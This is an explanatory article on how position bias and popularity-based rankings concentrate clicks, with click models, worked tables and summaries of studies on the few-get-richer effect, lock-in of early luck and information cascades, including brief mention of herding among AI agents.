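# The few-get-richer effect: how position bias and popularity rankings concentrate clicks on a few items

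## How ranked lists collect clicks

When a list ranks items by the clicks they have already received, a category of items can attract more clicks in total if it has few members than if it has many. This is called the few-get-richer effect. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) illustrates it with a model of a search engine that ranks 20 news sources by popularity, some left-leaning and the rest right-leaning. In the model, the left-leaning sources together draw more clicks when there are 3 of them than when there are 17.

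Left-leaning readers will look for a left-leaning source even if it ranks low on the page. If there are only three, their clicks concentrate on those three and move them up the ranking. Near the top, the three also get clicks from readers who have no preference and mostly click what they see first. If there are 17 left-leaning sources, left-leaning readers spread their clicks over all 17, and the three right-leaning sources move up instead.

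A class is a category of items that some users prefer to another category. An indifferent user has no preference between the classes. The traffic share of an item or a class is the fraction of all clicks that go to it. The few-get-richer effect is a claim about how a class's traffic share changes with the number of items in it.

### What a click records

A ranked list is a set of items that a site presents in order, with the most prominent place at the top. Search results are one example. Other examples in *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) are the "Trending" tab on X, the "Explore" sections of YouTube, Pinterest and LinkedIn, and r/popular, the page Reddit shows to visitors who are not logged in. Platforms build these lists from signals such as views, clicks and shares, and mostly keep the exact formulas secret.

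When a user clicks, the platform can log the item and its position, but not which other items the user noticed or what they would have picked had the order been different. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a click means the user thinks the item is good.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students who used Google to answer ten set questions. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more. To test whether this was because the first result was better, the researchers had judges rank the results by how promising they looked, and secretly swapped the top two for some students. These students still tended to click whichever result came first, even when the judges preferred the second. Another group saw the whole list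 in reverse order and clicked results that the judges thought worse. So a click depends on the item, its position, and the other items on the page. The reordering phase was small, with usable eye-tracking data from 16 people, but it changed the order of the results directly, unlike studies of ordinary click logs.

Clicks do carry information if they are read as comparisons between results. Suppose a user gets seven results and clicks the first, third and fifth. People tend to read from the top down, so this user probably saw the second result and skipped it, which suggests that the third is better than the second, and the fifth better than both the second and the fourth. The clicks aren't enough to conclude that the three clicked results are good, and they give no information about the sixth and seventh, which the user may never have reached. In the first phase of the study, comparisons drawn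 this way agreed with the judges about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for the judges' agreement with one another. The researchers called clicks "informative but biased". A plain click count loses these comparisons because it adds one per click, regardless of which results the user skipped.

### Position bias and the rank factor

Position bias is the tendency to click an item because it stands higher in a list, whatever the item is. The usual way to model it, which Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, set out before extending it, splits the chance of a click into two factors:

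$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k \times \zeta_{q,d}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the chance that the user examines position $k$, and $\zeta_{q,d}$ is the chance that the user finds item $d$ attractive given the search or context $q$. Only the clicks are observable, and many pairs of values fit the same clicks, so the click rate alone can't separate a mediocre item in a good position from a good item in a poor one. For example, an item that users examine half the time and find attractive 40% of the time gets clicked on 20% of its showings, and so does an item that users examine a quarter of the time and find attractive 80% of the time.

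The way out is to move the same item around. If an item appears sometimes at position 2 and sometimes at position 8, its attractiveness cancels when one divides one click rate by the other, and what remains is the effect of position. Chan and colleagues used this idea with 585 participants, rotating the same ten Reddit posts through the ten places so that each post kept its neighbours, and found that the odds of choosing a post were about 40% lower in the bottom half of the page than at the top. (The two-factor model is a simplification even so. It puts the whole effect of position into whether people look, and the Cornell students looked at both of the top results and still favoured the first.)

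Work on the few-get-richer effect uses a more compact version with a single number for position bias, the rank factor β. An item is β times likelier to be clicked than if it stood one place lower, all else equal. In the model of Germano and colleagues each user clicks exactly one item from a list of $M$, and the chance that it is the item at rank $r$ is

$$\rho = \frac{\beta^{M-r}\,\varphi}{\sum \beta^{M-r'}\,\varphi'}$$

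where $\varphi$ is the user's propensity to click that item if rank played no part, and the sum in the denominator runs over every item in the list. With β = 1 rank drops out altogether.

For example, in a list of 20 equally good items, every $\varphi$ is the same and cancels. Germano and colleagues estimated β at 1.22 from an experiment in which people picked one of 20 pictures of cats and dogs. With that value, if the bottom item has a weight of 1, the next one up has a weight of 1.22, the one above that 1.22², and so on to the top item, whose weight is 1.22¹⁹, or about 43.7. The weights add up to about 238, and each item's traffic share is its weight divided by that total.

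| Place in the list | Traffic share, β = 1.22 | Traffic share, no position bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18.4% | 5% |
| 2nd | 15.1% | 5% |
| 3rd | 12.3% | 5% |
| 10th | 3.1% | 5% |
| 20th | 0.4% | 5% |
| Top three together | 45.8% | 15% |
| Bottom ten together | 12.0% | 50% |

Each item gets only 1.22 times as many clicks as the one below it, but over the 19 steps from the bottom of the list to the top, this compounds to almost 44 times as many clicks for the top item as for the bottom one, though the two are equally good. Only the first seven items get more than the 5% share that an even split would give them.

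The assumption that the same factor applies at every step, from 1st to 2nd and from 19th to 20th, is made for convenience. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) use the same β in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis with a power law, which falls steeply at first and then flattens.

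### From clicks back to rank

So far the order of the list has been fixed. A popularity-based ranking is a list ordered by the clicks each item has received so far, and it makes the order depend on the very clicks that the order influences. In the simplest version that D'Ignazi and colleagues study, every item starts with a popularity of zero and a random order breaks the ties. A user arrives and clicks something, that item's popularity goes up by one, the system re-sorts the list, and the next user sees the new order. (Other versions give extra credit when a like or share follows the click.)

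In the worked example, the first user has about a 3% chance of clicking the item in 10th place. If that happens, the item has the only click and moves to the top, where the next user has about an 18% chance of clicking it, even though its quality hasn't changed. A one-click lead can be lost early on. But while an order holds, the top item's lead over the 10th grows by about 15 clicks in every 100, so the order becomes harder to overturn the longer it lasts.

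Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, ran a simulation that nearly isolates the loop. A thousand artificial users posted, commented and reacted for 30 simulated days. Whenever a user wanted to react or comment, the system offered a feed of 12 posts from the previous 36 hours and the user picked one at random, so a post's quality could not affect its chance of being picked. With the feed ordered by popularity, the correlation between a post's early popularity and its later exposure reached 0.98 within two hours. Fewer than 2% of posts and comments appeared in anyone's feed, compared with about 38% when the newest came first. Position works more crudely here than it does with β, since it matters only whether a post is among the 12, not where it ranks within them. The simulation is deliberately simple and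 does not represent any real platform, but because its users chose at random, the concentration can only have come from the ranking rule and the size of the feed.

The loop also gives online approval a second effect that a private compliment lacks. *Good Question!* (2026) reports an experiment with randomly assigned upvotes on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It notes that an upvote encourages the person who asked and also changes how the site displays the question, which may bring in more answers.

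### Rich-get-richer and few-get-richer

The rich-get-richer effect occurs when items that are ahead gain more because they are ahead. Robert K. Merton described it for scientific reputation in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drawing largely on interviews that his fellow sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had conducted with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly complained that when a famous and an unknown scientist write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets most of the credit. One physicist had been irritated early on to see well-known people get credit for things he had also worked out, and by the time of the interview he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton took the name "Matthew effect" from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "For unto every one that hath shall be given".

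Merton's evidence was testimony, though it came from people who had gained by the effect and so had little reason to invent it. He also saw a use for the effect, because scientists read very little of what their colleagues publish and a known name helps a paper get noticed. He cites a finding that any one chemist reads about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals. Ranked lists involve the same trade-off, since a user facing thousands of items needs them in some order, and other people's clicks are at least a clue to which are worth seeing.

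The few-get-richer effect grows out of this process but concerns classes of items rather than single items. In rich-get-richer dynamics, whichever item gets ahead tends to stay ahead, and if the items are equally good, it could be any of them. Under the few-get-richer effect, items in a smaller class should rank above similar items in a larger one, so the smaller class as a whole collects more traffic because it is small.

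Position bias of the size in the worked example is not enough to make a class of items get more clicks when it has fewer items. With 20 equally attractive items, three left-leaning sources at the very top would take 46% of the clicks, while seventeen would take 54% even in the bottom 17 places. To produce the effect, Germano and colleagues also assume that a person's chance of picking a class does not depend on how many items it holds. A good part of the case for the effect rests on this assumption.

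### Three views of popularity rankings

Whether this is a problem depends on how popularity relates to quality. Quality means how good an item is by a measure that does not depend on its rank, such as ratings from people who cannot see how popular it is. If clicks determined quality, the top item would be the best by definition. In the first phase of the Google study, Joachims and colleagues got an independent measure by shuffling the results before the judges saw them. Quality is also separate from class, so an excellent right-leaning article is no worse because a left-leaning reader prefers to skip it.

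There are three views of what popularity-based rankings do. The first is that they preserve luck, because early clicks are partly accidental and the feedback loop locks them in, so a rerun would produce a different order. The second is that they favour the smaller class of items, so their errors lean in a predictable direction. The third is that they find good items, because every click carries some information and the list pools it. These views are partly compatible. In *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, Germano and Sobbrio (2018) derive an "advantage of the fewer" and, from the same model, show that popularity rankings lead people to correct information better than random ones do, roughly when people's own information is not too noisy and their taste for agreeable news is not too strong. Which view fits a given list depends on whether the platform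 ranks by clicks, how strongly position affects clicks, whether people choose between classes the way the model assumes, and how closely clicks follow quality.

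## The view that popularity rankings preserve early luck

A popularity-based ranking can permanently keep a worse item above a better one. This happens when the worse item gains more clicks from being on top than the better item gains from its quality, so a lead that began by chance keeps growing.

### How much better an item must be to overtake

Take a list of two items, A and B, and suppose that users would click A $q$ times as often as B if rank played no part. With $q = 1.15$, A is 15% better. ("Better" here means only that people find it more attractive to click.) Suppose also that B got lucky early and stands one place above A. In the click model of Germano and colleagues, B's weight is then β and A's weight is $q$, so

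$$\frac{P(\text{click B})}{P(\text{click A})} = \frac{\beta}{q}$$

B gets more clicks than A whenever β is larger than $q$. The list counts clicks and nothing else, so B's lead grows on average and B keeps its place. If $q$ is larger than β, A gets more clicks even from the lower place and sooner or later overtakes. The same comparison holds for any two neighbours in a longer list, because the denominator in the click formula is the same for both and cancels. (In the few-get-richer model, a comparison of the same form, with the ratio of class sizes in place of $q$, settles which class comes out on top.)

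With β at 1.22, the value from the cat and dog pictures, an item that is 15% better gets 48.5% of the clicks from second place, and the worse item above it gets 51.5%. The worse item's lead grows by about three clicks in every hundred, so the better item can stay in second place forever. An item that is 30% better gets 51.6% of the clicks from second place, so it rises to first.

The opposite order is stable too. If the item that is 15% better happens to get ahead first, it collects 58.4% of the clicks and stays ahead. Both orders are therefore possible limit rankings, and a rerun with the same two items could produce a different winner. (The Music Lab experiments, in which separate groups of listeners ranked the same songs, are the best-known real version of such a rerun.)

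### How often the worse item wins

That both outcomes are possible doesn't mean that they are equally likely. Analytis, Cerigioni and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Choice and Self-Reinforcing Rankings*, worked out the odds for two items that start level. When an item is one click ahead, the chance that it ever loses that lead equals the loser's click chance divided by the leader's. For A this ratio is $s_A = 1/(\beta q)$ and for B it is $s_B = q/\beta$. So A's one-click lead lasts for ever with probability $1 - s_A$, and B's with probability $1 - s_B$. If the lead does vanish, the two are level again and the contest restarts. Writing $t$ for the chance that A gets the next click from a tie, this gives

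$$P(\text{A ends on top}) = \frac{t\,(1-s_A)}{t\,(1-s_A) + (1-t)\,(1-s_B)}$$

The table applies the formula to the click model with β = 1.22, with a random order whenever the two items are tied.

| How much better A is | A's share of clicks when on top | A's share of clicks when below | Chance that A ends on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 55.0% | 45.0% | 50% |
| 5% | 56.2% | 46.3% | 62% |
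| 10% | 57.3% | 47.4% | 74% |
| 15% | 58.4% | 48.5% | 85% |
| 20% | 59.4% | 49.6% | 96% |
| 30% | 61.3% | 51.6% | 100% |

Luck matters a lot when two items are nearly equal, and less as the gap between them approaches 22%. When two items start level, the ranking usually puts the better one first if they differ by 15%.

Items on real lists seldom start with equal clicks, though, and a head start greatly changes the odds. Suppose B went online first and has 10 clicks when A arrives. If A is 15% better, B ends up on top 53% of the time, compared with 15% without the head start. With a head start of 100 clicks, B ends up on top more than 99% of the time. An item that is 30% better is certain to end up on top eventually, but the two items must receive about 3,000 clicks in total before it makes up a deficit of 100.

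The odds can also differ when the effect of rank isn't a fixed factor. In the working paper's example, 70% of students choose textbook A when it is the more popular one, and 40% choose it when it is not. If the textbooks start out equally popular, A ends up as the leader 68% of the time. The first few dozen choices thus largely determine whether A ends up with 70% or 40% of the market.

A threshold of this kind also appears in a model fitted to people's judgements of right and wrong answers. For *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020), Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues hired about 1,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to answer questions such as how many dots a picture contained. One group guessed freely. The other two groups chose the better of two answers, which the researchers had put in random order. When people knew nothing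 about the order, 52% picked the top answer, compared with 59% when it was labelled as the more popular one.

The researchers then fitted a model in which some people choose at random, a fraction $p$ take the top answer whatever it is, and the rest take the answer closest to their own guess. With the popularity label, $p$ was about 0.2. The better answer is then sure to end on top only if more than $1/(2(1-p))$, or 62.5%, of the people who choose on merit would choose it. Below that level the worse answer was often still first after 20,000 simulated votes. Without the label $p$ was only 0.05, which puts the threshold at about 53% and leaves little room for luck. Most of the lock-in in this model therefore comes from telling people which answer is popular. (People made the single choices, but the long contests are simulations.)

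### Longer lists

Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2023), in *Ranking-Based Rich-Get-Richer Processes*, proved results for any number of items when the next click depends only on the current order, so that a lead of one click affects the next user as much as a lead of a million. Their main condition is that, in every pair of items, at least one gains clicks faster than the other, on average, whenever it ranks above it. In the β model, the better item of each pair does so, and if two items are equally good, both do.

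Under this condition, the order eventually stops changing with probability one. Each item then has a fixed chance of getting the next click, and its share of traffic converges to that chance. An order can be final if and only if it gives each item a higher chance of being clicked than the item below it.

For the β model this means that an order can last if no item is β or more times better than the item directly above it. This condition applies only to neighbours, so errors can add up down the list. For example, if β = 1.22, three items can stay in exactly the wrong order when each is 20% better than the one above it, although the third is then 44% better than the first. This would be rare, because the items would get 33.9%, 33.3% and 32.8% of the clicks from top to bottom, and with differences this small chance would usually break up the order early on.

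The starting order can determine which item wins, or it can affect only how likely each item is to win. If every user clicked only the top item, whichever item started ahead would always win. But if every item keeps some chance of a click in every possible order, no start rules out any of the possible limits. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic call the initial state irrelevant in this case. That is true of which limits are possible, but the initial state can still affect how likely each one is. In the two-item example, a head start of 100 clicks leaves both outcomes possible but makes one of them almost certain.

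The proof also assumes that the list and the way people choose never change and that old clicks never expire. It doesn't show how long the order takes to settle, and a news story may be out of date before that happens.

### Which kinds of choice lead to this

The result would be of limited interest if it held only for the β formula. Analytis, Cerigioni and colleagues show that several standard models of choice meet the condition:

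- People go down the list and take the first item that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing.
- People give each place in the list a fixed amount of attention, as in the β model.
- People consider only the top few items and choose among those.
- People get some extra satisfaction from an item because it ranks high.

Satisficing can produce quite bad orders. Suppose there are three items, which 80%, 60% and 40% of users would find good enough. Four of the six orders can be final, and one of those four has the worst item first and the best last. In that order 40% of users take the worst item, 36% take the middle one and 19% take the best, though 80% would take the best if it were first. The bad order harms users less than it harms the best item. Just under 5% of users find nothing they want in any order, and the bad order mainly makes users look at more items,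 1.84 on average instead of the 1.28 they would look at if the items were ranked from best to worst.

The condition is harder to establish when users have different tastes. The working paper checks the β model with one kind of user and describes the extension to the three kinds in Germano and colleagues' model as straightforward, but the condition can fail there. In an example with two left-leaning sources and one right-leaning source, two thirds of readers click only left-leaning sources and the rest click only the right-leaning one. With β = 1.22, a left-leaning source gets 37% of all clicks when it is directly above the other left-leaning source and 30% when directly below it. The right-leaning source gets 33% in any position. Whether a left-leaning source gets more clicks than the right-leaning one therefore depends on the position of the other left-leaning source, which the condition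 does not allow. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic give a more extreme example of this kind in which the order still settles, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### Delay instead of lock-in on the early web

Cho and Roy (2004) raised the worry about luck in web search early on, in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*. Google ranked pages largely by PageRank, a score that rises with the number of links to a page and gives more weight to links from important pages. People find the top pages through search, and some add links to them, which pushes those pages further up. A new page has few links, so few people find it, however good it is.

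Cho and Roy first studied real links by downloading 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and comparing the 7.8 million pages that appeared in both snapshots. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start received more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% received almost none. This doesn't prove that search engines were the cause, since popular pages may also have been better. Cho and Roy noted that nobody could observe the same web without search engines, so they turned to a model.

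In the model, a page's popularity $P$ is the fraction of all web users who like it, and its quality $Q$ is the chance that a visitor likes it. Popularity grows as

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = c\,P^{k}\,(Q - P)$$

where $P^k$ stands for the number of visits and $c$ is a constant. If people only follow links from page to page, visits are proportional to popularity and $k = 1$. If people find pages only through a search engine, Cho and Roy put $k$ at 9/4. They got this figure by combining two measurements. In search logs from AltaVista, the chance of a click fell with the 3/2 power of a result's rank, and across the web a page's rank number fell with the 3/2 power of its PageRank. The difference between 1 and 9/4 is large. A page that 90% of users like gets 9 times the visits of a page that 10% like if people follow links, and 140 times if people search.

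They then followed a page that every visitor likes but that only one user in 100 million knows at the start. It became popular after about 25 units of time in the link model and about 1,650 in the search model, 66 times as long. This ratio compares two extremes and depends on how obscure the page is at the start. In the search model, the page stays nearly invisible for almost the whole period and then becomes popular almost at once.

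Still, popularity keeps rising as long as $P$ is below $Q$, so every page eventually gets the popularity that its quality merits. Cho and Roy count the people who like a page, and each person can come to like it only once, so an established page stops growing when everybody has seen it. Early luck can delay a good page's rise in their model, possibly by decades, but it doesn't change the page's final place. The two-item model doesn't guarantee this because it counts clicks, which have no upper limit, so the leader can keep pulling away.

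Pandey, Roy, Cho and colleagues later explained in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* that this hurts new pages most because popularity is very weakly correlated with quality among pages with few visits so far.

### Information cascades

Early luck can also last without any ranked list. In an information cascade, people infer from others' choices which option is good, and follow those choices even against their own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee's 1992 herding model is a standard example. One of several options is correct, and some people get a private, possibly wrong, hint about which one it is. Each person sees what earlier people chose but not what hints they had. Once an option is two votes ahead of all the others, it is reasonable for everyone to choose it, even people whose own hint favors another. Later choices then reveal nothing about later hints, so the crowd can keep choosing a wrong option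 forever.

People may click the top item because they see it first, so position bias doesn't require anyone to care what others think. A cascade can happen whatever order the options are in, but it requires people to see others' choices and treat them as evidence. Shuffling a list would therefore remove the effect of position bias but not the cascade.

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind with AI agents instead of people. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose which of 114 economics articles to read in full. They saw the titles and abstracts in shuffled order, with a count of how many earlier agents had picked each article. Articles that started with five fictitious picks, assigned at random, were chosen 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the others. In a larger experiment without fictitious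 picks, the articles' overall popularity ranking was nearly the same whether or not agents could see the counts (correlation 0.95). The agents' shared preferences were strong enough to keep most favourites in place, and the counts mainly concentrated choices on fewer articles.

When a site both shows popularity and sorts by it, the effects of popularity and position are hard to separate. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment with people and AI agents. In one condition, popularity determined position, so position bias could account for part of the herding there. Most of the AI models showed little position bias when the order was random, and less than the human participants did. But when a group's early choices influence later ones, even a small position bias could be enough to make everyone converge on whatever was at the top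 early on.

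## The view that popularity rankings favour the smaller category

In a popularity-based ranking, an item can hold its place as long as the item below it is less than β times as attractive. In Germano and colleagues' model, an item becomes more attractive when its class has fewer members. Items in a small enough class therefore overtake items in a large one, even if the large class starts at the top. The item that ends up first then comes from the small class, though which one it is still depends on chance.

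### Three types of user

The model has $M$ items, $M_1$ of them in class 1 and $M_0$ in class 0. In the news example, class 1 is the left-leaning sources and class 0 the right-leaning ones. Some users prefer class 0, some prefer class 1 and the rest are indifferent. Each user has a number γ, the chance that the user would click something in class 0 if rank played no part. It is above ½ for users who prefer class 0, below ½ for users who prefer class 1, and exactly ½ for indifferent users. The user's propensity to click a particular item is then

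$$\varphi = \frac{\gamma}{M_0} \text{ for an item in class 0}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{1-\gamma}{M_1} \text{ for an item in class 1}$$

As before, the chance of a click on an item at rank $r$ is proportional to $\beta^{M-r}\varphi$, and the list re-sorts after each click.

Dividing by $M_0$ and $M_1$ makes the model behave as if the user first chose a class, left or right, and then picked at random among its sources. With β = 1, the number of sources in a class would not affect the class's total traffic, but it would greatly affect the traffic to each source. The table shows the propensities with 3 left-leaning and 17 right-leaning sources, for users who pick their preferred side 80% of the time.

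| User | Each of the 3 left-leaning sources | Each of the 17 right-leaning sources |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 26.7% | 1.2% |
| Indifferent | 16.7% | 2.9% |
| Right-leaning | 6.7% | 4.7% |

In the last row, a right-leaning reader who chooses a left-leaning source only one time in five is still more likely to click any given left-leaning source than any given right-leaning one, because those few clicks are split among only three sources.

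The middle row matters most for the theory. Germano and colleagues write that indifferent users "click exclusively based on rank", but in the formula these users also split their clicks evenly between the classes before rank has any effect. If indifferent users instead had the same propensity to click every item, and 40% of users would click only the left and 40% only the right, the three left-leaning sources would get at most 49% of the traffic, even if they held the top three places. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether people choose the class first.

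### Why the smaller class rises

Suppose for now that every user is indifferent. Take an item of class 1 that stands one place below an item of class 0. The ratio of their chances of a click is

$$\frac{P(\text{click the class 1 item})}{P(\text{click the class 0 item})} = \frac{1/M_1}{\beta/M_0} = \frac{M_0}{\beta M_1}$$

The lower item gets more clicks if $M_0/M_1$ is larger than β. In that case an item's advantage from belonging to the small class outweighs the disadvantage of standing one place lower, so it eventually moves up. The same thing then happens with the next class 0 item above it, until all the class 1 items are at the top. Since $M_0 = M - M_1$, the condition is the same as

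$$M_1 < \frac{M}{1+\beta}$$

With 20 items and β = 1.22, the right-hand side is 9.01, so a class of nine or fewer items always rises to the top. The outcome is undetermined only when each class has ten items.

A stronger position bias makes the condition harder to meet. With β = 2, a class must have six items or fewer to be sure of rising. If eight items compete with twelve, each of the eight has an advantage of only a factor of 1.5, which is not enough to make up for one place in the list. The few-get-richer effect requires position bias, but when the bias is strong, whichever class gets ahead early can stay there.

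Germano and colleagues compare two lists of $M$ items each. In the first, class 1 has fewer than $M/(1+\beta)$ items. In the second, it has more than $\beta M/(1+\beta)$, so class 0 is the smaller class. After enough users, class 1 gets a larger share of the clicks in the first list than in the second, provided that the fraction $p$ of users committed to each class (those who never click the other class) is small enough.

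The proof has three steps:

1. The order with the whole small class at the top can last. Within each class, the higher item gets more clicks because of position bias. At the border between the classes, the last item of the small class has both a better place and a higher propensity than the first item of the large class.
2. No other order can last. In any other order, some item of the small class stands directly below an item of the large class. With no committed users, the lower item gets more clicks by the calculation above. The inequality is strict, so it survives if a few users are committed.
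3. The class at the top gets more than half of the clicks. An indifferent user's chance of clicking the small class is $A/(A+B)$, where $A$ is the average of $\beta^{M-r}$ over the places that the small class occupies, and $B$ is the average over the other places. The top places have the larger weights, so $A$ is larger than $B$. The committed users are equally numerous on both sides and cancel out.

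Step 2 shows that only one arrangement of the classes can last, but the items within a class can be in any order. With 3 left-leaning sources, β = 1.22 and only indifferent users, the top source gets 33% of all clicks, the next 27% and the third 22%, and luck determines which source comes first. The view that rankings preserve luck and the view that they favour the smaller class can therefore both be right about the same list.

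The proof compares average clicks and doesn't show that the order stops changing. The convergence theorem of Analytis and colleagues shows that it does when all users are indifferent, because they then choose in the same way.

The assumptions also require that committed users never cross over, that the two sides have equally many of them, and that $p$ is small. How small depends on the sizes of the classes. With 3 sources against 17 and β = 1.22, any $p$ works. With 8 against 12, a second ranking becomes possible once $p$ exceeds about 4%, and beyond about 12% the eight can no longer hold the top eight places. Germano and colleagues expect the effect to survive when the classes are nearly equal in size but have not proved it. A proof would require calculating the probability of each of several limit rankings.

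### The size of the advantage

The proposition compares a small class with a large one, and it doesn't imply that a class gains traffic each time it loses an item. For a list of 20 items and β = 1.22, the table gives the traffic share of class 1 in the limit ranking, or a range where several limit rankings are possible.

| Items in class 1 | All users indifferent | 40% committed to each class, 20% indifferent |
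|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 56% |
| 3 | 83% | 57% |
| 8 | 87% | 51–54% |
| 10 | 12–88% | 49–51% |
| 12 | 13% | 46–49% |
| 17 | 17% | 43% |
| 19 | 19% | 44% |

With indifferent users, the class's share rises slightly as it grows from one item to eight, then drops sharply when it becomes the larger class. A class of one holds only the first place, and the other class has the second, third and fourth, which are nearly as good. A class of eight holds all the prominent places and leaves the other class with the bottom twelve. In the long run, the smaller class beats the larger one, and how much smaller it is hardly matters.

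In simulations by Germano and colleagues, the share of class 1 instead fell steadily as the number of its items rose from 1 to 19, for every β they tried. They simulated 100 users choosing from 20 items, with every item starting on one click and the class 1 items at the bottom. In the baseline, β was 1.1, 40% of users preferred each class, and these users picked their preferred class 90% of the time.

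The difference arises mostly because a few items can climb the ranking faster than many. With the baseline settings, a lone class 1 item at the bottom has a 37% chance of getting the first user's click, about five times the chance of the item in first place. Since every item starts with one click, the first new click on it puts it at or near the top. The chance that it has no new click after five users is 10%. Eight class 1 items at the bottom have a combined chance of 38% of getting the first user's click, or less than 5% each, and they must all overtake the twelve items above them. After 100 users, many of them have not done so.

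Much of the slope would disappear if the simulation continued with more users. In the limit, the same settings give a lone item 60% of the traffic and a class of eight between 57% and 61%. The first hundred clicks may matter more than the limit for a news story that is out of date after a day, so the steady decline shouldn't be dismissed as an artefact. As Germano and colleagues point out, the decline does depend on where the items start, since a class that started at the top would not have to climb the ranking.

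They also varied β, using 1.1, 1.25 and 1.5. The smaller class got more traffic with a higher β, because the top places are then worth more. At the highest value, a single item that started at the bottom soon reached the top and took most of the clicks. (In the limit it would get 78%, compared with 60% at β = 1.1.)

### What preferences contribute

The proposition holds even with no committed users, and committed users weaken the effect. The usual explanation nevertheless starts with committed users, the left-leaning readers who seek out the few left-leaning sources.

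Committed users help raise the few items of their class in the ranking, but they would click that class in any order. Rank can sway only users willing to click either class, so a good position brings a class extra clicks only from them. If all users were committed, half to each class, each class would get 50% of the clicks whatever its size.

When 40% of users are fully committed to each class and β = 1.22, the three left-leaning sources still rise to the top, but their share is only 57%, against 43% for the seventeen right-leaning sources. Committed users split evenly, so the whole gap comes from the remaining 20%. If partisans instead pick the other side one time in five, the three sources get 76%, because right-leaning readers now also respond to rank. The effect is therefore largest when people care little about the difference between the classes but still choose a class before choosing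 an item. This combination is fairly unusual, and may be easier to find in choices between cats and dogs than in politics.

Committed readers also prevent a medium-sized class from taking all the top places. Suppose the eight sources of a smaller class fill places 1 to 8 and the twelve of the larger class fill places 9 to 20, with 40% of readers committed to each class. Readers committed to the larger class skip the first eight places, so they consider the source in 9th place first. It gets 8.5% of all clicks, compared with 3.2% for the source in 8th place, and moves up. The two classes end up mixed, and the smaller class gets between 51% and 54% of the traffic. The simulations show the same pattern. The items of class 1 quickly reached the top when there were two of them, spread out over the list when there were nine, and ended up below the two items of the other class when there were eighteen.

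To check the role of indifferent users, Germano and colleagues simulated populations in which 20%, 60% and 90% of users were indifferent and the rest were fully committed. The effect grew with the share of indifferent users. The limit rankings show the same pattern. At β = 1.1, a class of three gets 54%, 62% and 68% of the traffic, respectively.

The effect does not require the two classes to have equally many fans. Germano and colleagues tried several ratios, up to seven users who prefer the larger class for each one who prefers the smaller, with 20% indifferent. In every case, a class got more clicks with few items than with many, though not necessarily most of the clicks. With the ratio of seven to one, the less preferred class would get 26% of the clicks if rank played no part. In the limit ranking with β = 1.1, it gets 38% if it has 3 items, which is almost half more, and 17% if it has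 17, which is about a third less.

### The advantage of the fewer

Germano and Sobbrio derived the "advantage of the fewer" in 2018 from a model of people who search for the answer to a factual question, such as whether to vaccinate a child. They published the final version of the paper in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020.

In their model the question has a true and a false answer, and each website reports one of them and never changes it. Each person searches once and clicks one site. Searchers arrive with an opinion, which is right with probability $p$, and a belief about which answer most websites give, which is right with probability μ. (The letters $p$ and γ mean different things here from what they mean in the 2019 model.) A site that agrees with both is worth 1 to the searcher, and one that agrees with neither is worth 0. A site that agrees only with the searcher's own opinion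 is worth γ, and one that agrees only with the supposed majority is worth 1 − γ. So γ measures searchers' taste for like-minded news. As in the later model, a site's worth is then divided by the number of sites that give the same answer.

The ranking is not an ordered list. Every site has a score, the scores add up to 1, and the chance of a click is proportional to the score times the worth. After each search the score of every site moves a little towards its latest chance of a click:

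$$r_t = \frac{\kappa\, r_{t-1} + \rho_{t-1}}{\kappa + 1}$$

Here $r$ is the site's score, $\rho$ is its chance of a click and κ sets how slowly the ranking changes. Searchers don't treat a high score as evidence that a site is right, so the model has no information cascade.

Suppose there are 21 websites, most of which report the truth, with $p$ = 0.55, γ = 0.33 and μ = 1, so that everybody knows which answer the majority gives. The 55% of searchers who hold the right opinion never click a false site, because their opinion matches the majority's answer. The other 45% hold an opinion that conflicts with it. If the ranking were random, they would choose a false site 33% of the time, and false sites would get 0.45 × 0.33, or about 15% of all clicks, however many of them there were.

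Now suppose there is one false site and popularity sets the scores. The false site starts with a score of 1/21, or 4.8%, like all the others. It gets 15% of the clicks, so its score rises. Torn searchers then choose it more often, which raises its score further. This continues until the site's score equals its share of the clicks, which happens when torn searchers click it 86% of the time and it gets 39% of all clicks. Its share can't rise above 45%, because only torn searchers, who make up 45% of all searchers, ever click it.

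Germano and Sobbrio give a formula for the final share of a single false site:

$$\rho_{\text{false}} = 1 - \frac{\gamma p (M-1)}{\gamma M - 1}$$

Setting score equal to click share for $F$ false sites gives the more general

$$\rho_{\text{false}} = \frac{(1-p)\,\gamma\,(M-F) - (1-\gamma)\,F}{\gamma M - F}$$

When false sites are a small minority and the numerator is negative, their share falls to zero. The table applies this to the example.

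| False sites out of 21 | All false sites together | Each false site | Each true site | All false sites, random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 3.1% | 15% |
| 2 | 30% | 15% | 3.7% | 15% |
| 3 | 17% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 15% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.9% | 15% |

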